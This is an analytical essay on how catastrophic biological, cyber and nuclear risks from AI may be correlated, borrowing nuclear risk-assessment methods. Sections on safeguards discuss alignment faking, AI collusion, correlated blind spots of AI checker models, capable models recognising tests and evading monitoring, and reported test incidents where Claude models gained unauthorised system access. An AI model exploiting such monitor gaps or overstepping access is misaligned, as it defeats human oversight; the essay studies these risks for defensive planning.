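In the example, the probability of both catastrophes happening in the same decade is 0.16%, whether calculated as 4% × 4% (cyber, then biological given cyber) or 2% × 8% (biological, then cyber given biological). An expert who accepts the marginal probabilities but answers 8% to both conditional questions has contradicted herself, because the two products are then 0.32% and 0.16%. Biological catastrophes happen in 2% of decades and cyber catastrophes in 4%, so at most half of the decades with a cyber catastrophe can also have a biological one. An answer of 60% would mean that both happen in 2.4% of decades, which is more than the 2% that have a biological catastrophe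 at all.

Asking people directly for a correlation sometimes works better than asking conditional questions. *Assessing Dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of eliciting dependence and found that asking for a correlation was the most accurate. Participants also found it easier, and it produced fewer contradictions. This finding probably doesn't carry over to rare catastrophes, because few people have any feel for the difference between very small correlations. In this example, a correlation of 0.03 means that a cyber catastrophe doubles the chance of a biological one, and 0.06 means that it triples it. The same study found that averaging the answers from several methods improved accuracy, so an analyst could also ask how many out of 1,000 decades would contain both catastrophes and compare the results.

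The wording of the question also matters, because news that hackers had used a stolen AI model should raise the estimated chance of a biological attack more than news that they had used no AI. An analyst who asks about both cases can see how much of the dependence an expert attributes to AI and how much to other causes, such as rivalry between great powers.

McCaslin and colleagues tried conditional questions about AI on a larger scale. They interviewed 24 people, turned their suggestions into 75 forecasting questions, and asked eight superforecasters how each answer would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. When compared with popular questions from forecasting websites, the most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. It scored 6.3% of the maximum possible value, while a question about whether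 extinction-level pathogens would become feasible scored 1.4%. The exercise took a lot of work, but its method is more useful here than its numbers because the forecasters made difficult judgements about low probabilities very quickly.

### When beliefs are correlated and events may not be

Participants in the 2022 tournament who rated one risk high tended to rate the others high. This correlation is between people's opinions and does not show that the risks are linked. It could have arisen even if every participant believed that the catastrophes were independent.

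Averaging forecasts can make two catastrophes look dependent even when every forecaster thinks they are independent. Suppose one forecaster gives each catastrophe a 10% chance and another gives each a 1% chance. Their joint probabilities are then 1% and 0.01%, which average about 0.5%. But if the catastrophes were independent and each had the average probability of 5.5%, the joint probability would be only about 0.3%.

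The extra dependence is legitimate if the forecasters disagree about some fact that affects both risks, such as how fast AI will advance, because whoever is right about that fact will be closer to the truth on both catastrophes. If one forecaster is just more pessimistic, the extra dependence is an artefact.

Either explanation could apply to the tournament. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meeting. That movement takes existential risk seriously, so some participants had probably absorbed the same arguments. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that personality played a part, particularly openness to unusual ideas and a sense that the world is dangerous. The way people use numbers could also matter. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages made estimates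 of extinction risk about a million times lower. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who were more used to such probabilities. But anything that shifts all of one person's answers in the same direction will make the risks look connected.

A survey could test for this by including a hazard that AI can hardly affect, such as an asteroid impact. If people who worry about pandemics and cyberattacks also give high figures for asteroids, temperament is a likely explanation. If the link disappears when the analyst compares only people who expect similar progress in AI, a shared assumption about AI is more likely. In either case, the analyst should calculate the dependence from each person's conditional answers before combining the results across people. McCaslin and colleagues did this with their measure of how informative each question was, and warn that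 group averages can lead to quite different conclusions.

### One uncertain number used in several places

A model can also underestimate joint failures if it multiplies average probabilities for components that share an unknown failure rate. Suppose a plant has two pumps of the same type, and the analyst thinks this type fails either 0.2% or 1.8% of the time, with equal probability. Each pump's average failure probability is 1%, and multiplying the two averages gives a 0.01% chance that both fail. This is too low because both pumps have the same failure rate, whichever it is. If the rate is 0.2%, both fail 0.0004% of the time, and if it is 1.8%, both fail 0.0324% of the time. The average is 0.0164%, which is 64% higher than 0.01%, even if nothing physical links the two pumps.

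Nuclear analysts call this the *state-of-knowledge correlation*. Apostolakis and Kaplan drew attention to it in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981). An estimate that is too low for one pump is also too low for an identical pump, so the errors can't cancel out.

The two-state model has the same feature. In it, hazardous AI multiplies both the biological and the cyber risk by six. If the analyst bases both multipliers on the same study of AI's usefulness to attackers, and the true multiplier is equally likely to be two or ten, the chance of both catastrophes in a decade rises from 0.16% to 0.22%.

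A shared input also widens the spread of the total. Suppose the probability of the hazardous state is either 5% or 35%, with equal chances, instead of a firm 20%. The three risks then add up to 4.9% or 10.3%. Analysts often calculate such ranges by having a computer draw thousands of random values for each uncertain input. If the program draws this probability separately for each risk, it will often combine a high value for pandemics with a low value for nuclear war. The total then reaches one of its two extremes only a quarter of the time, and its standard deviation falls from 2.7 percentage points to 1.7. This understates the uncertainty, because all three risks depend on the same unknown probability.

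This kind of dependence comes from not knowing the true multiplier, so research can reduce it. Learning the multiplier would change only the estimate of the danger, whereas containing AI would make both catastrophes less likely.

### How many links to include

Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume their inputs are independent and rarely justify the assumption. They give the counterexample of a cyberattack model with separate probabilities for writing malware and for avoiding detection. An AI that is good at one is probably good at the other, so treating the two as independent underestimates the chance that an attacker can do both. Touzet and colleagues make a similar criticism of published estimates and want risk models to represent dependence explicitly.

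The number of links quickly becomes a problem as inputs are added. A model with n inputs has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five inputs have ten pairs and ten inputs have 45. Each link needs an estimate with its own uncertainty, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this can defeat the purpose of adding the links. Participants in their workshop also doubted that the available data could support very detailed models, which can give a false sense of accuracy.

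A common-cause model avoids the worst drawbacks of both. If ten inputs all depend on the AI state, the analyst needs ten links instead of 45, and the correlations between the inputs follow from those ten. This works as long as the AI state is the main thing the inputs share. One factor dominates benchmark scores, which gives some support for that assumption where the inputs describe AI's abilities, but not where they describe governments or attackers. An analyst might therefore add a second shared variable, such as great-power rivalry, and leave out any further links that don't change a decision.

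Wisakanto and colleagues recommend reporting risks with little historical data in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. The choice between independence, two AI states and a shared shock doesn't change which of these bands the chance of at least one catastrophe falls in, but it can change the band for the chance of all three.

### Tests for a reviewer

Nobody can check the model against a record of catastrophes, so a reviewer has to look for weaknesses in other ways, most simply by changing one input at a time. In the table, halving a link means halving the extra risk that hazardous AI adds to that catastrophe.

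| Change to the two-state model | At least one catastrophe | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.28% | 0.32% |
| Hazardous AI has a 5% chance instead of 20% | 4.78% | 0.12% |
| Hazardous AI has a 50% chance | 12.27% | 0.72% |
| Biological link halved | 6.86% | 0.24% |
| Cyber link halved | 6.38% | 0.22% |
| Nuclear link halved | 7.03% | 0.27% |

Over the ranges tested, the probability of hazardous AI matters much more than the strength of any one link, so better evidence about that probability would help most. But the ranges are judgements, and a reviewer who varied that probability only from 15% to 25% would have reached a different conclusion.

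Each result should also fall within the bounds set by the marginal probabilities. If the chance of hazardous AI is 50%, the separate risks are 3.5%, 7% and 2.5%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe must be between 7% and 13%. In this model, it must also be no higher than the 12.5% that independence would give. The 12.27% in the table meets both conditions. This check can reveal a mistake, but a figure that passes could still be badly wrong.

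The 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* shows how easily bounds can be turned into an estimate. When it was unclear how strongly two failures were linked, the study sometimes estimated the probability of both by taking the geometric mean of the probability under independence and the highest possible probability. Applied to all three catastrophes in the two-state example, this method gives the square root of 0.0013% × 1.6%, or about 0.045%. That figure uses no evidence about AI, and it is nearly eight times the model's own.

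In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported to the NRC that it couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. But it concluded that the error ranges were "greatly understated", partly because the study team could not quantify common-cause failures. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary.

The study's ranking of risks held up better than its estimates of total risk. It had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that had preoccupied regulators. Two months after the NRC's announcement, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give different totals for the damage and still rank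 the possible countermeasures in the same order, which may be all that a decision-maker needs. The agreement is worth less if both models rely on the same panel of experts, because both could contain the panel's mistakes.

A reviewer can check whether a ranking survives when the inputs change. Suppose one measure would halve the chance of hazardous AI, another would halve cyber risk in both AI states, and a third would halve nuclear risk in both. The cyber measure always beats the nuclear one in this example, because cyber risk is higher in both states. Whether it beats the AI measure depends on the chance of hazardous AI. At 20%, the cyber measure cuts the chance of at least one catastrophe by 1.9 percentage points and the AI measure cuts it by 1.7. Above about 25%, the AI measure cuts it more. An analyst who can't rule out either side of 25% therefore can't say which of the two does more.

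To test the causal map, the reviewer has to draw rival maps that fit the same table of risks, because changing the numbers won't reveal a mistake in the map. In the original model, containing AI in every decade cuts the chance of at least one catastrophe from 7.28% to 3.95%. If great-power rivalry is the real reason that nuclear war is more likely when AI is hazardous, containing AI cuts the chance only to 4.53%. If rivalry also explains the higher biological and cyber risks, containing AI leaves the chance at 7.28%.

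Before the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, nuclear risk assessments usually considered one reactor at a time, which left out causes that reactors share. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut the site off from the grid, then a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. If each reactor had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of melting down in a year, all three would melt down in the same year about once in a trillion years. Operators had prepared the site for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the water reached about 14. Several reactors relied on that same estimate, so the error affected them all.

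The reactors also harmed each other. An explosion at reactor 1 damaged cables that workers had laid to restore power to reactor 2. Hydrogen from reactor 3 flowed through shared exhaust pipes into the building of reactor 4, which had no fuel in its core, and exploded there. A model with the tsunami as the only link would have accounted for the meltdowns but not for the explosion at reactor 4. The equivalent check for AI is to assume, for each pair of catastrophes, that one has already happened, and ask how it would affect the people and equipment preventing the other.

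## Checking whether the safeguards would fail together

The safeguards against a single catastrophe can depend on each other, just as the catastrophes can. Methods from nuclear reactor safety apply most directly here, because a catastrophe often requires several layers of protection to fail, in the same way that a reactor loses cooling only if all its pumps fail. Correlation between layers raises the risk of a catastrophe, sometimes enormously, whereas correlation between catastrophes slightly lowers the chance that at least one occurs.

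Suppose three layers stand between an attacker and an epidemic, and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get past all three. Now suppose each layer fails 5% of the time when AI is contained and 30% when it is hazardous, and the hazardous state again has a probability of 20%. Each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, but the share of attacks that get past all three is

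0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.3³ = 0.55%,

which is five and a half times higher.

### The layers for each risk

Sienicki and Sienicki give an illustrative sequence in which alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention and finally recovery all fail. That order suits a system that escapes control. A version that also covers misuse could look like this:

| Layer | Biological | Cyber | Nuclear | Serves more than one risk? |
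|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the model | Refusing help with pathogens | Refusing help with intrusions | Rules on where armed forces use AI | Yes, biological and cyber |
| Monitoring of users | Flagging suspicious biology requests | Flagging suspicious coding requests | Little role | Yes, biological and cyber |
| Barriers outside the model | DNA screening, locked pathogen collections | Patches, isolated networks | Guarded warheads, launches that need several people | Mostly no |
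| Detection | Disease surveillance | Intrusion alarms | Radar and satellites | Partly, since intrusion alarms also protect warning systems |
| Emergency response | Hospitals and vaccines | Engineers who restore power | Hotlines and crisis advisers | Yes, through senior officials, electricity and communications |

The safeguards that the three risks share are mostly in the first and last layers. A few AI companies run the first two layers, and the same governments direct the emergency response to all three.

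An analyst should count only the layers that a particular attacker has to get through. A state with its own virologists doesn't need a chatbot's help, so the first two layers offer no protection against that state.

### Do alignment techniques fail independently?

Developers often stack several techniques within the top layer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, an October 2025 paper by Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, examines how much protection this adds. In its example of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent and one in ten if they fail in exactly the same cases. If even a tenth of each technique's failures came from a condition that defeats all ten, that chance would be about 1%, or 100 million times higher than with independent failures.

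Dung and Mai chose seven techniques and seven *failure modes*, which they define as conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They used existing literature to assess whether each condition could cause each technique to fail. The counts below come from their summary table.

| Failure mode | Techniques it could defeat, out of seven | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The system carries over its safety training to new situations in dangerous ways | 6 | 0 |
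| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| The system starts pretending to be aligned early in its development | 4 | 0 |
| Training on one narrow bad behaviour makes the system misbehave widely | 4 | 0 |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | 4 | 0 |
| AI systems collude | 3 | 1 |
| Developers won't accept the cost of the technique | 2 | 1 |

Three of the techniques are cheap and fit the way companies already train models: training a model on people's ratings of its answers, training it on an AI's ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one. All three share five of the seven failure modes, so counting them as three independent layers would greatly overstate the protection.

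Other combinations look better, such as *debate* with *representation engineering*. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The two techniques share only one failure mode, dangerous generalisation from training, so Dung and Mai want more research on combining them. However, nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

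The paper contains no experiments or probabilities, so it cannot supply a correlation for a risk model. Two techniques can share a failure mode and still rarely fail together. Suppose a condition arises in 10% of cases, and each of two techniques fails in half of those cases and in no others. Both could then fail together in anywhere from 0% to 5% of all cases, depending on how much their failures overlap. Some of the paper's judgements are also unsettled. A technique called iterated amplification is rated in the summary table as not prone to deception or collusion, but is described in the discussion as possibly prone to both. The paper also leaves out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, so it covers only part of the protection in the top two layers.

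### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Companies increasingly use one AI model to check another's work, which helps only if the checker notices what the first model got wrong. If two checkers miss a problem with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Two checkers that each miss 10% of problems would both miss 1% of them if their misses were independent, but 3.7% if their misses had a correlation of 0.3.

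*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often 15 openly available models made the same mistakes when judging whether statements were true. On average, a pair of models both accepted 13.3% of the false statements. Reading the verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers lowered the figure to 9.1%, but only because those verdicts were more accurate, and the errors were just as correlated.

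Using models from different families did little to reduce the share of false statements that both models accepted. With one way of reading the models' internal activity, the share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, although the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a buyer would do better to test a particular pair than to rely on the suppliers' names.

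Larger panels have the same problem. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about as much independent information as two votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions.

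Using more accurate models may not make the safeguards less likely to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they are more accurate. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from two providers shared some confident errors, but in a sample of only 46 questions.

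These studies mostly use fixed questions with known answers, and it is unclear how well the results carry over to spotting dangerous requests. The checkers' errors could be more correlated in practice, because an attacker looks for requests that get past every checker.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that works without knowing the right answers. A reviewer asks both models about a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The check gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models consistently get the answer backwards.

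### One switch or one supplier behind several layers

Two safeguards can also fail together because they depend on the same piece of ordinary software. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes a case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking of dangerous requests and the logging that should have revealed misuse.

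In a fault tree, an analyst would model a setting shared by the filter and the log as its own event, as they would a power supply shared by two pumps. Multiplying the failure rates of the filter and the log would miss this shared cause.

Anthropic later used one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the conversations for harmful requests. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from tests of the safeguards. That is fairly reassuring, but if one Claude model had wrongly treated a request as harmless, another might do the same.

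A shared supplier caused a similar problem in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. As is standard in such tests, they were also running without the cyber safeguards of the released models, so the isolation of the test had to make up for the missing safeguards.

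### The same people answering two emergencies

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person reading one per minute would need about 77 working years to get through them. Companies are therefore likely to keep using one AI to check another, even if they know that the two make correlated errors.

Governments face a similar shortage in a crisis. A pandemic and a large cyberattack would need different specialists but decisions from the same ministers, and hospitals need the electricity that the cyberattack may have cut off.

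Suppose a biological emergency and a cyber emergency each have a 10% chance of happening in a given year. The response to either one normally fails 10% of the time, and a failed response leads to a catastrophe. If both happen in the same year and overload the people in charge, each response fails 40% of the time.

| | Emergencies are independent | Emergencies tend to coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of both emergencies | 1% | 4% |
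| At least one catastrophe, without overload | 1.99% | 1.96% |
| At least one catastrophe, with overload | 2.44% | 3.76% |

Correlation slightly lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe when there is no overload, as it did in the two-state model, but raises that chance by more than half when there is. The two-state model held each catastrophe's own probability fixed, but an overloaded response makes each catastrophe more likely. An analyst who asks separate panels about pandemics and cyberattacks will probably miss this effect, because each panel is likely to assume that the government can give its full attention to the emergency that panel is considering.

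The 40% is invented, and the true figure depends on how much the two emergencies rely on the same responders and resources. Separate command teams and backup power for hospitals would lower it. AI that takes over routine work might also lower it, unless both teams rely on the same AI system and it fails when they need it.

### Safety arguments that rest on one premise

A developer's reasons for believing that a model is safe can also be linked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests, and that monitoring and other measures would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment.

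In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

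Limited capability is an excellent safeguard while it lasts. Dung and Mai note that the AI systems of 2010 were incapable of causing a catastrophe. But greater capability would remove this safeguard and weaken the other arguments for safety at the same time. A more capable model is more likely to recognise a test and behave well during it, and more likely to get past monitoring. Experience with weaker models is also a poorer guide to its behaviour.

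These invented figures show the effect for a model that does have a dangerous tendency:

| | Limited model | Highly capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Tests miss the tendency | 10% | 50% |
| Monitoring misses a harmful attempt | 10% | 50% |
| The attempt succeeds if nobody intervenes | 1% | 50% |
| All three | 0.01% | 12.5% |

Suppose the developer is 95% sure that the model is limited. The chance of all three is then 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 12.5%, or about 0.63%, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the premise is wrong. If the developer instead averaged each row separately and multiplied the averages, the result would be about 0.05%, roughly a thirteenth of the correct figure.

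METR has relied on the same premise before. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. It found the company's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, because other evidence indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields.

That premise is getting harder to defend. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities, though it thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues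 (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Any safety case that depends on an AI having limited capability should include a second calculation that assumes the AI is not so limited. If the remaining safeguards look weak in that calculation, the developer has only one layer of protection, even if the safety case makes many arguments.

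### Layers that have little to do with AI

Many downstream layers of protection share very little with AI safeguards. The guards at a store of nuclear material and the lock on a freezer of dangerous pathogens don't depend on how a company trained its chatbot. If every alignment technique failed, an attacker would still have to obtain the materials. On this view, the correlated failures above matter less than they seem to, because they affect only part of the protection.

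A mediocre safeguard of a different kind can add more protection than another good one of the same kind. If an AI checker misses 10% of dangerous requests, adding a second, equally good checker whose failures have a correlation of 0.3 with the first's leaves 3.7% of those requests getting past both. Adding a physical control instead, one that fails 20% of the time but independently of the checker, leaves 2%. Nuclear experience also supports this, since very few recorded common-cause failures crossed from one system to another.

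The objection is strongest for biological attacks by small groups, who need physical materials and have few other ways to get them. It is weaker for cyberattacks, where an intruder may need only a computer, though isolated networks and manual controls still help. Guarding nuclear warheads stops thieves, but it doesn't stop a government from launching its own because of a false alarm.

Physical controls can also become linked to AI later. A DNA company might replace its human reviewers with the same model its customers use to design their orders. A laboratory might manage its locks over a network that AI-assisted hackers can enter. A severe pandemic would also make some of the guards ill.

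An analyst can look for such links by listing what each layer needs to work, including its software, suppliers, staff, electricity and assumptions about AI. The analyst then crosses out one item at a time and checks which layers would still work. For the DNA company, losing the shared model would disable both the chatbot's refusals and the order screening, but not the locked freezer. The list needs updating whenever somebody automates a layer, because a previously independent safeguard may now run on the same model as the others.

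## Deciding where mitigation should go

A government with a limited budget can spend it on AI itself or on the separate catastrophes. A single measure aimed at AI, as a common cause, lowers several risks. In the two-state example, such a measure should come before one against biological or nuclear risk, but after an equally effective one against cyber risk.

### A cause-defence table for AI

The NRC's 1998 guidelines, NUREG/CR-5485, help engineers choose between remedies by matching the causes of shared failures with possible defences. For a plant with two pumps, sealing the control cabinets helps against humid air, and giving each pump its own maintenance crew keeps one crew from repeating a mistake on both. Neither helps if both pumps have the same design flaw. A table of causes and defences makes gaps like this easy to spot.

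The table below does the same for AI. Its ratings are judgements based on the channels from AI to each risk. One of the measures is *pacing*, which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as moderating when developers build AI above a specified level of capability, either in one country or internationally.

| Type | Measure | Cause it acts on | Biological | Cyber | Nuclear |
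|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Access limits | Misuse by a developer's own users | Strong | Strong | None |
| Upstream | Security of model weights | Theft by criminals or governments | Some | Some | Weak |
| Upstream | Testing before release | Dangerous abilities or aims that the developer has missed | Some | Some | Weak |
| Upstream | Pacing | Capabilities that grow faster than safeguards | Some | Some | Some |
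| Downstream | DNA-synthesis screening | Purchase of a pathogen's DNA | Strong | None | None |
| Downstream | Software patching | Known flaws in software | None | Strong | Weak |
| Downstream | Nuclear crisis communication | False alarms and misread intrusions | None | None | Strong |

The upstream measures do little about nuclear war, because governments with warheads will have powerful AI whatever limits a company places on its customers. A ban on connecting AI to missile-warning systems would help more, but it would not change the biological and cyber risks. For setting priorities, it therefore belongs with the downstream measures, even though it acts on AI.

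The experts who forecast epidemic risk judged DNA screening and restrictions on AI models together, so their forecasts support adopting both but don't show how much each would reduce the risk.

### Two measures of importance

Nuclear analysts calculate *importance measures* to show how much each cause matters, which a cause-defence table doesn't do. According to the NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, the two in common use are the Fussell-Vesely measure and risk achievement worth.

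The *Fussell-Vesely measure* is the share of the risk that vanishes if a cause is removed. *Risk achievement worth* is the number of times the risk rises if the cause is certain. Write R for the present risk, R₀ for the risk if the cause never occurs and R₁ for the risk if it always does. Then

Fussell-Vesely = (R − R₀) / R and risk achievement worth = R₁ / R.

In the two-state example, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a decade is 7.28%. It would be 3.95% if AI were certain to stay contained and 20.59% if AI were certain to be hazardous. The Fussell-Vesely measure for the hazardous state is therefore (7.28 − 3.95) / 7.28, or 46%, and its risk achievement worth is 20.59 / 7.28, or 2.8.

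A study that Battelle Columbus Laboratories prepared for the NRC used *risk reduction worth* to identify the plant features that engineers should improve, and *risk achievement worth* to identify those they should keep reliable. Risk reduction worth is R / R₀ and carries the same information as the Fussell-Vesely measure. *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application* (Vesely and Davis, 1985) proposed using such measures to direct inspections and upgrades.

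The distinction matters most when a safeguard already works well. Suppose the hazardous state had a probability of only 1%. Eliminating that state would cut the total risk by just 4% (the Fussell-Vesely measure), but losing the AI safeguards would make a catastrophe about five times as likely (a risk achievement worth of 5). Improving the safeguards would therefore achieve little, but cutting their budget could greatly increase the risk. An official who looked only at the Fussell-Vesely measure might miss this and decide that the safeguards were a poor use of money.

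Fussell-Vesely shares overlap, as but-for shares do. In the two-state example they are 46% for hazardous AI, 51% for cyber catastrophes, 25% for biological ones and 20% for nuclear ones, which add up to more than 140%. They are therefore unsuitable as proportions for dividing a budget. The NRC notes that different measures give different insights, and an expert panel makes the final decision about which equipment counts as important.

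### Does the common cause come first?

Importance measures describe the effect of removing a cause entirely, but most real mitigations only reduce it. The next table compares mitigations that each halve one quantity. Those aimed at a single catastrophe halve its probability in both AI states.

| Measure | At least one catastrophe | At least two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.28% | 0.32% |
| Halve the chance of hazardous AI | 5.61% | 0.18% |
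| Halve biological risk | 6.38% | 0.21% |
| Halve cyber risk | 5.41% | 0.19% |
| Halve nuclear risk | 6.56% | 0.24% |

Acting on AI beats acting on biological or nuclear risk by a wide margin, but halving cyber risk does slightly better still.

A short derivation explains why. When catastrophes are rare, the chance of at least one is close to the sum of the separate risks. Each of those has two parts: the risk that would exist if AI stayed contained, and the extra risk that comes from the chance of hazardous AI. For domain j, call the first part cⱼ and the second aⱼ. A measure that cuts the probability of hazardous AI by a fraction r removes

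r × (a₁ + a₂ + a₃),

while a measure that cuts the whole of one risk by the same fraction removes

r × (cⱼ + aⱼ).

The r cancels out, so for equal proportional cuts, the upstream measure reduces risk more when AI's added risk across all domains exceeds all the risk in the single domain that the other measure targets. In the example, AI adds 1.0 percentage points to biological risk, 2.0 to cyber risk and 0.6 to nuclear risk, or 3.6 in total. That is more than all biological risk (2.0) or all nuclear risk (1.6), but less than all cyber risk (4.0).

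An analyst can apply the rule without algebra by comparing totals in a ledger. The ledger of 1,000 decades, which used the same probabilities, had 36 catastrophes in the AI column and row totals of 20, 40 and 16. The upstream measure is better than a measure aimed at a single row if that row's total is below 36, as it is for the rows with 20 and 16.

Subtracting aⱼ from both sides makes the condition easier to argue about. The upstream measure is the better choice if AI adds more risk to the *other* domains than domain j would have with AI contained. AI adds 2.6 points outside biology, which exceeds biology's background risk of 1.0, but it adds 1.6 points outside cyber, which is below cyber's background risk of 2.0. Someone who wants to put AI first therefore has to show that it substantially affects several risks. A very large effect on cyber risk alone wouldn't be enough, because a measure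 against cyber risk would remove the same share of that effect, plus the same share of the background risk.

The comparison with cyber risk is close enough for small changes to matter. Almost no upstream measure affects all three risks equally. If better security for model weights has no effect on nuclear risk, AI's added risk in this comparison falls to 3.0 points. The upstream measure is then still better than the biological one, but further behind the cyber one. But the example also leaves out catastrophes in which AI escapes control and uses no pathogen, cyberattack or warhead. The ledger's invented figure for those was four in 1,000 decades. Adding them to AI's original total raises it to 4.0 points and makes the upstream measure almost exactly level with the cyber one.

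The possibility of catastrophes coinciding also slightly strengthens the case for acting on AI. If one catastrophe in a decade kills 50 million people and two or more kill a billion in total, as assumed earlier, halving the chance of hazardous AI prevents about 2.1 million expected deaths and halving cyber risk prevents about 2.2 million. Acting on AI is therefore 97% as effective as acting on cyber risk at reducing expected deaths, compared with 89% as effective at reducing the chance of at least one catastrophe.

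### Cost, feasibility and the chance of success

The rule assumes that halving one thing is as easy as halving another, which is rarely true. Halving the world's cyber risk would mean replacing old software in a huge number of hospitals, factories and power stations. A better comparison multiplies each measure's effect by its chance of working and divides by its cost. With some invented figures:

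| Measure | Cut if it works | Chance it works | Expected cut | Cost | Cut per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of hazardous AI | 1.66 points | 40% | 0.67 points | $10 billion | 0.07 points |
| Halve biological risk | 0.89 points | 80% | 0.72 points | $4 billion | 0.18 points |
| Halve cyber risk | 1.87 points | 30% | 0.56 points | $20 billion | 0.03 points |

The cyber measure has the largest effect if it works, but it now ranks last. Nobody has good figures for these costs, and different guesses would give a different order. The exercise is still worth doing, since people who agree about the risks may disagree about priorities only because they assume different costs.

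The feasibility of upstream measures depends heavily on how many developers take part. Suppose four developers could each independently bring about the hazardous state, with a combined probability of 20%. Each then has about a 5.4% chance of doing so. If one of them became perfectly safe, the probability would fall only to 15.4%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would fall by about 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the biological measure achieves. One company acting alone therefore can't replace an upstream measure that binds the whole industry. DNA screening has a similar weakness, since an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

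The same worry applies between countries. If only American companies slow down, Chinese companies may reach the same capabilities anyway. Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This is plausible as long as Chinese developers depend on American work, but less so for any developer that can make progress alone. An analyst could represent this disagreement as a range of estimates for how much domestic rules lower the probability of the hazardous state.

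### If a measure fails or the model is wrong

Upstream measures, like linked safeguards, can fail against several risks at once. If a government relied on them and they failed completely, so that AI was certain to be hazardous, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 2.8 times as high as it is now. Downstream measures are most useful in that case. Halving cyber risk cuts the chance of at least one catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in a decade when AI is hazardous, compared with 1.0 point in a decade when it is contained.

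Downstream measures are partly insurance against upstream failure. If an upstream measure has already halved the chance of hazardous AI, halving cyber risk achieves 1.42 points instead of 1.87, about a quarter less. Officials can reasonably spend a little less on hospitals and patches if they are confident that the upstream measure will succeed, but should spend more if they doubt it.

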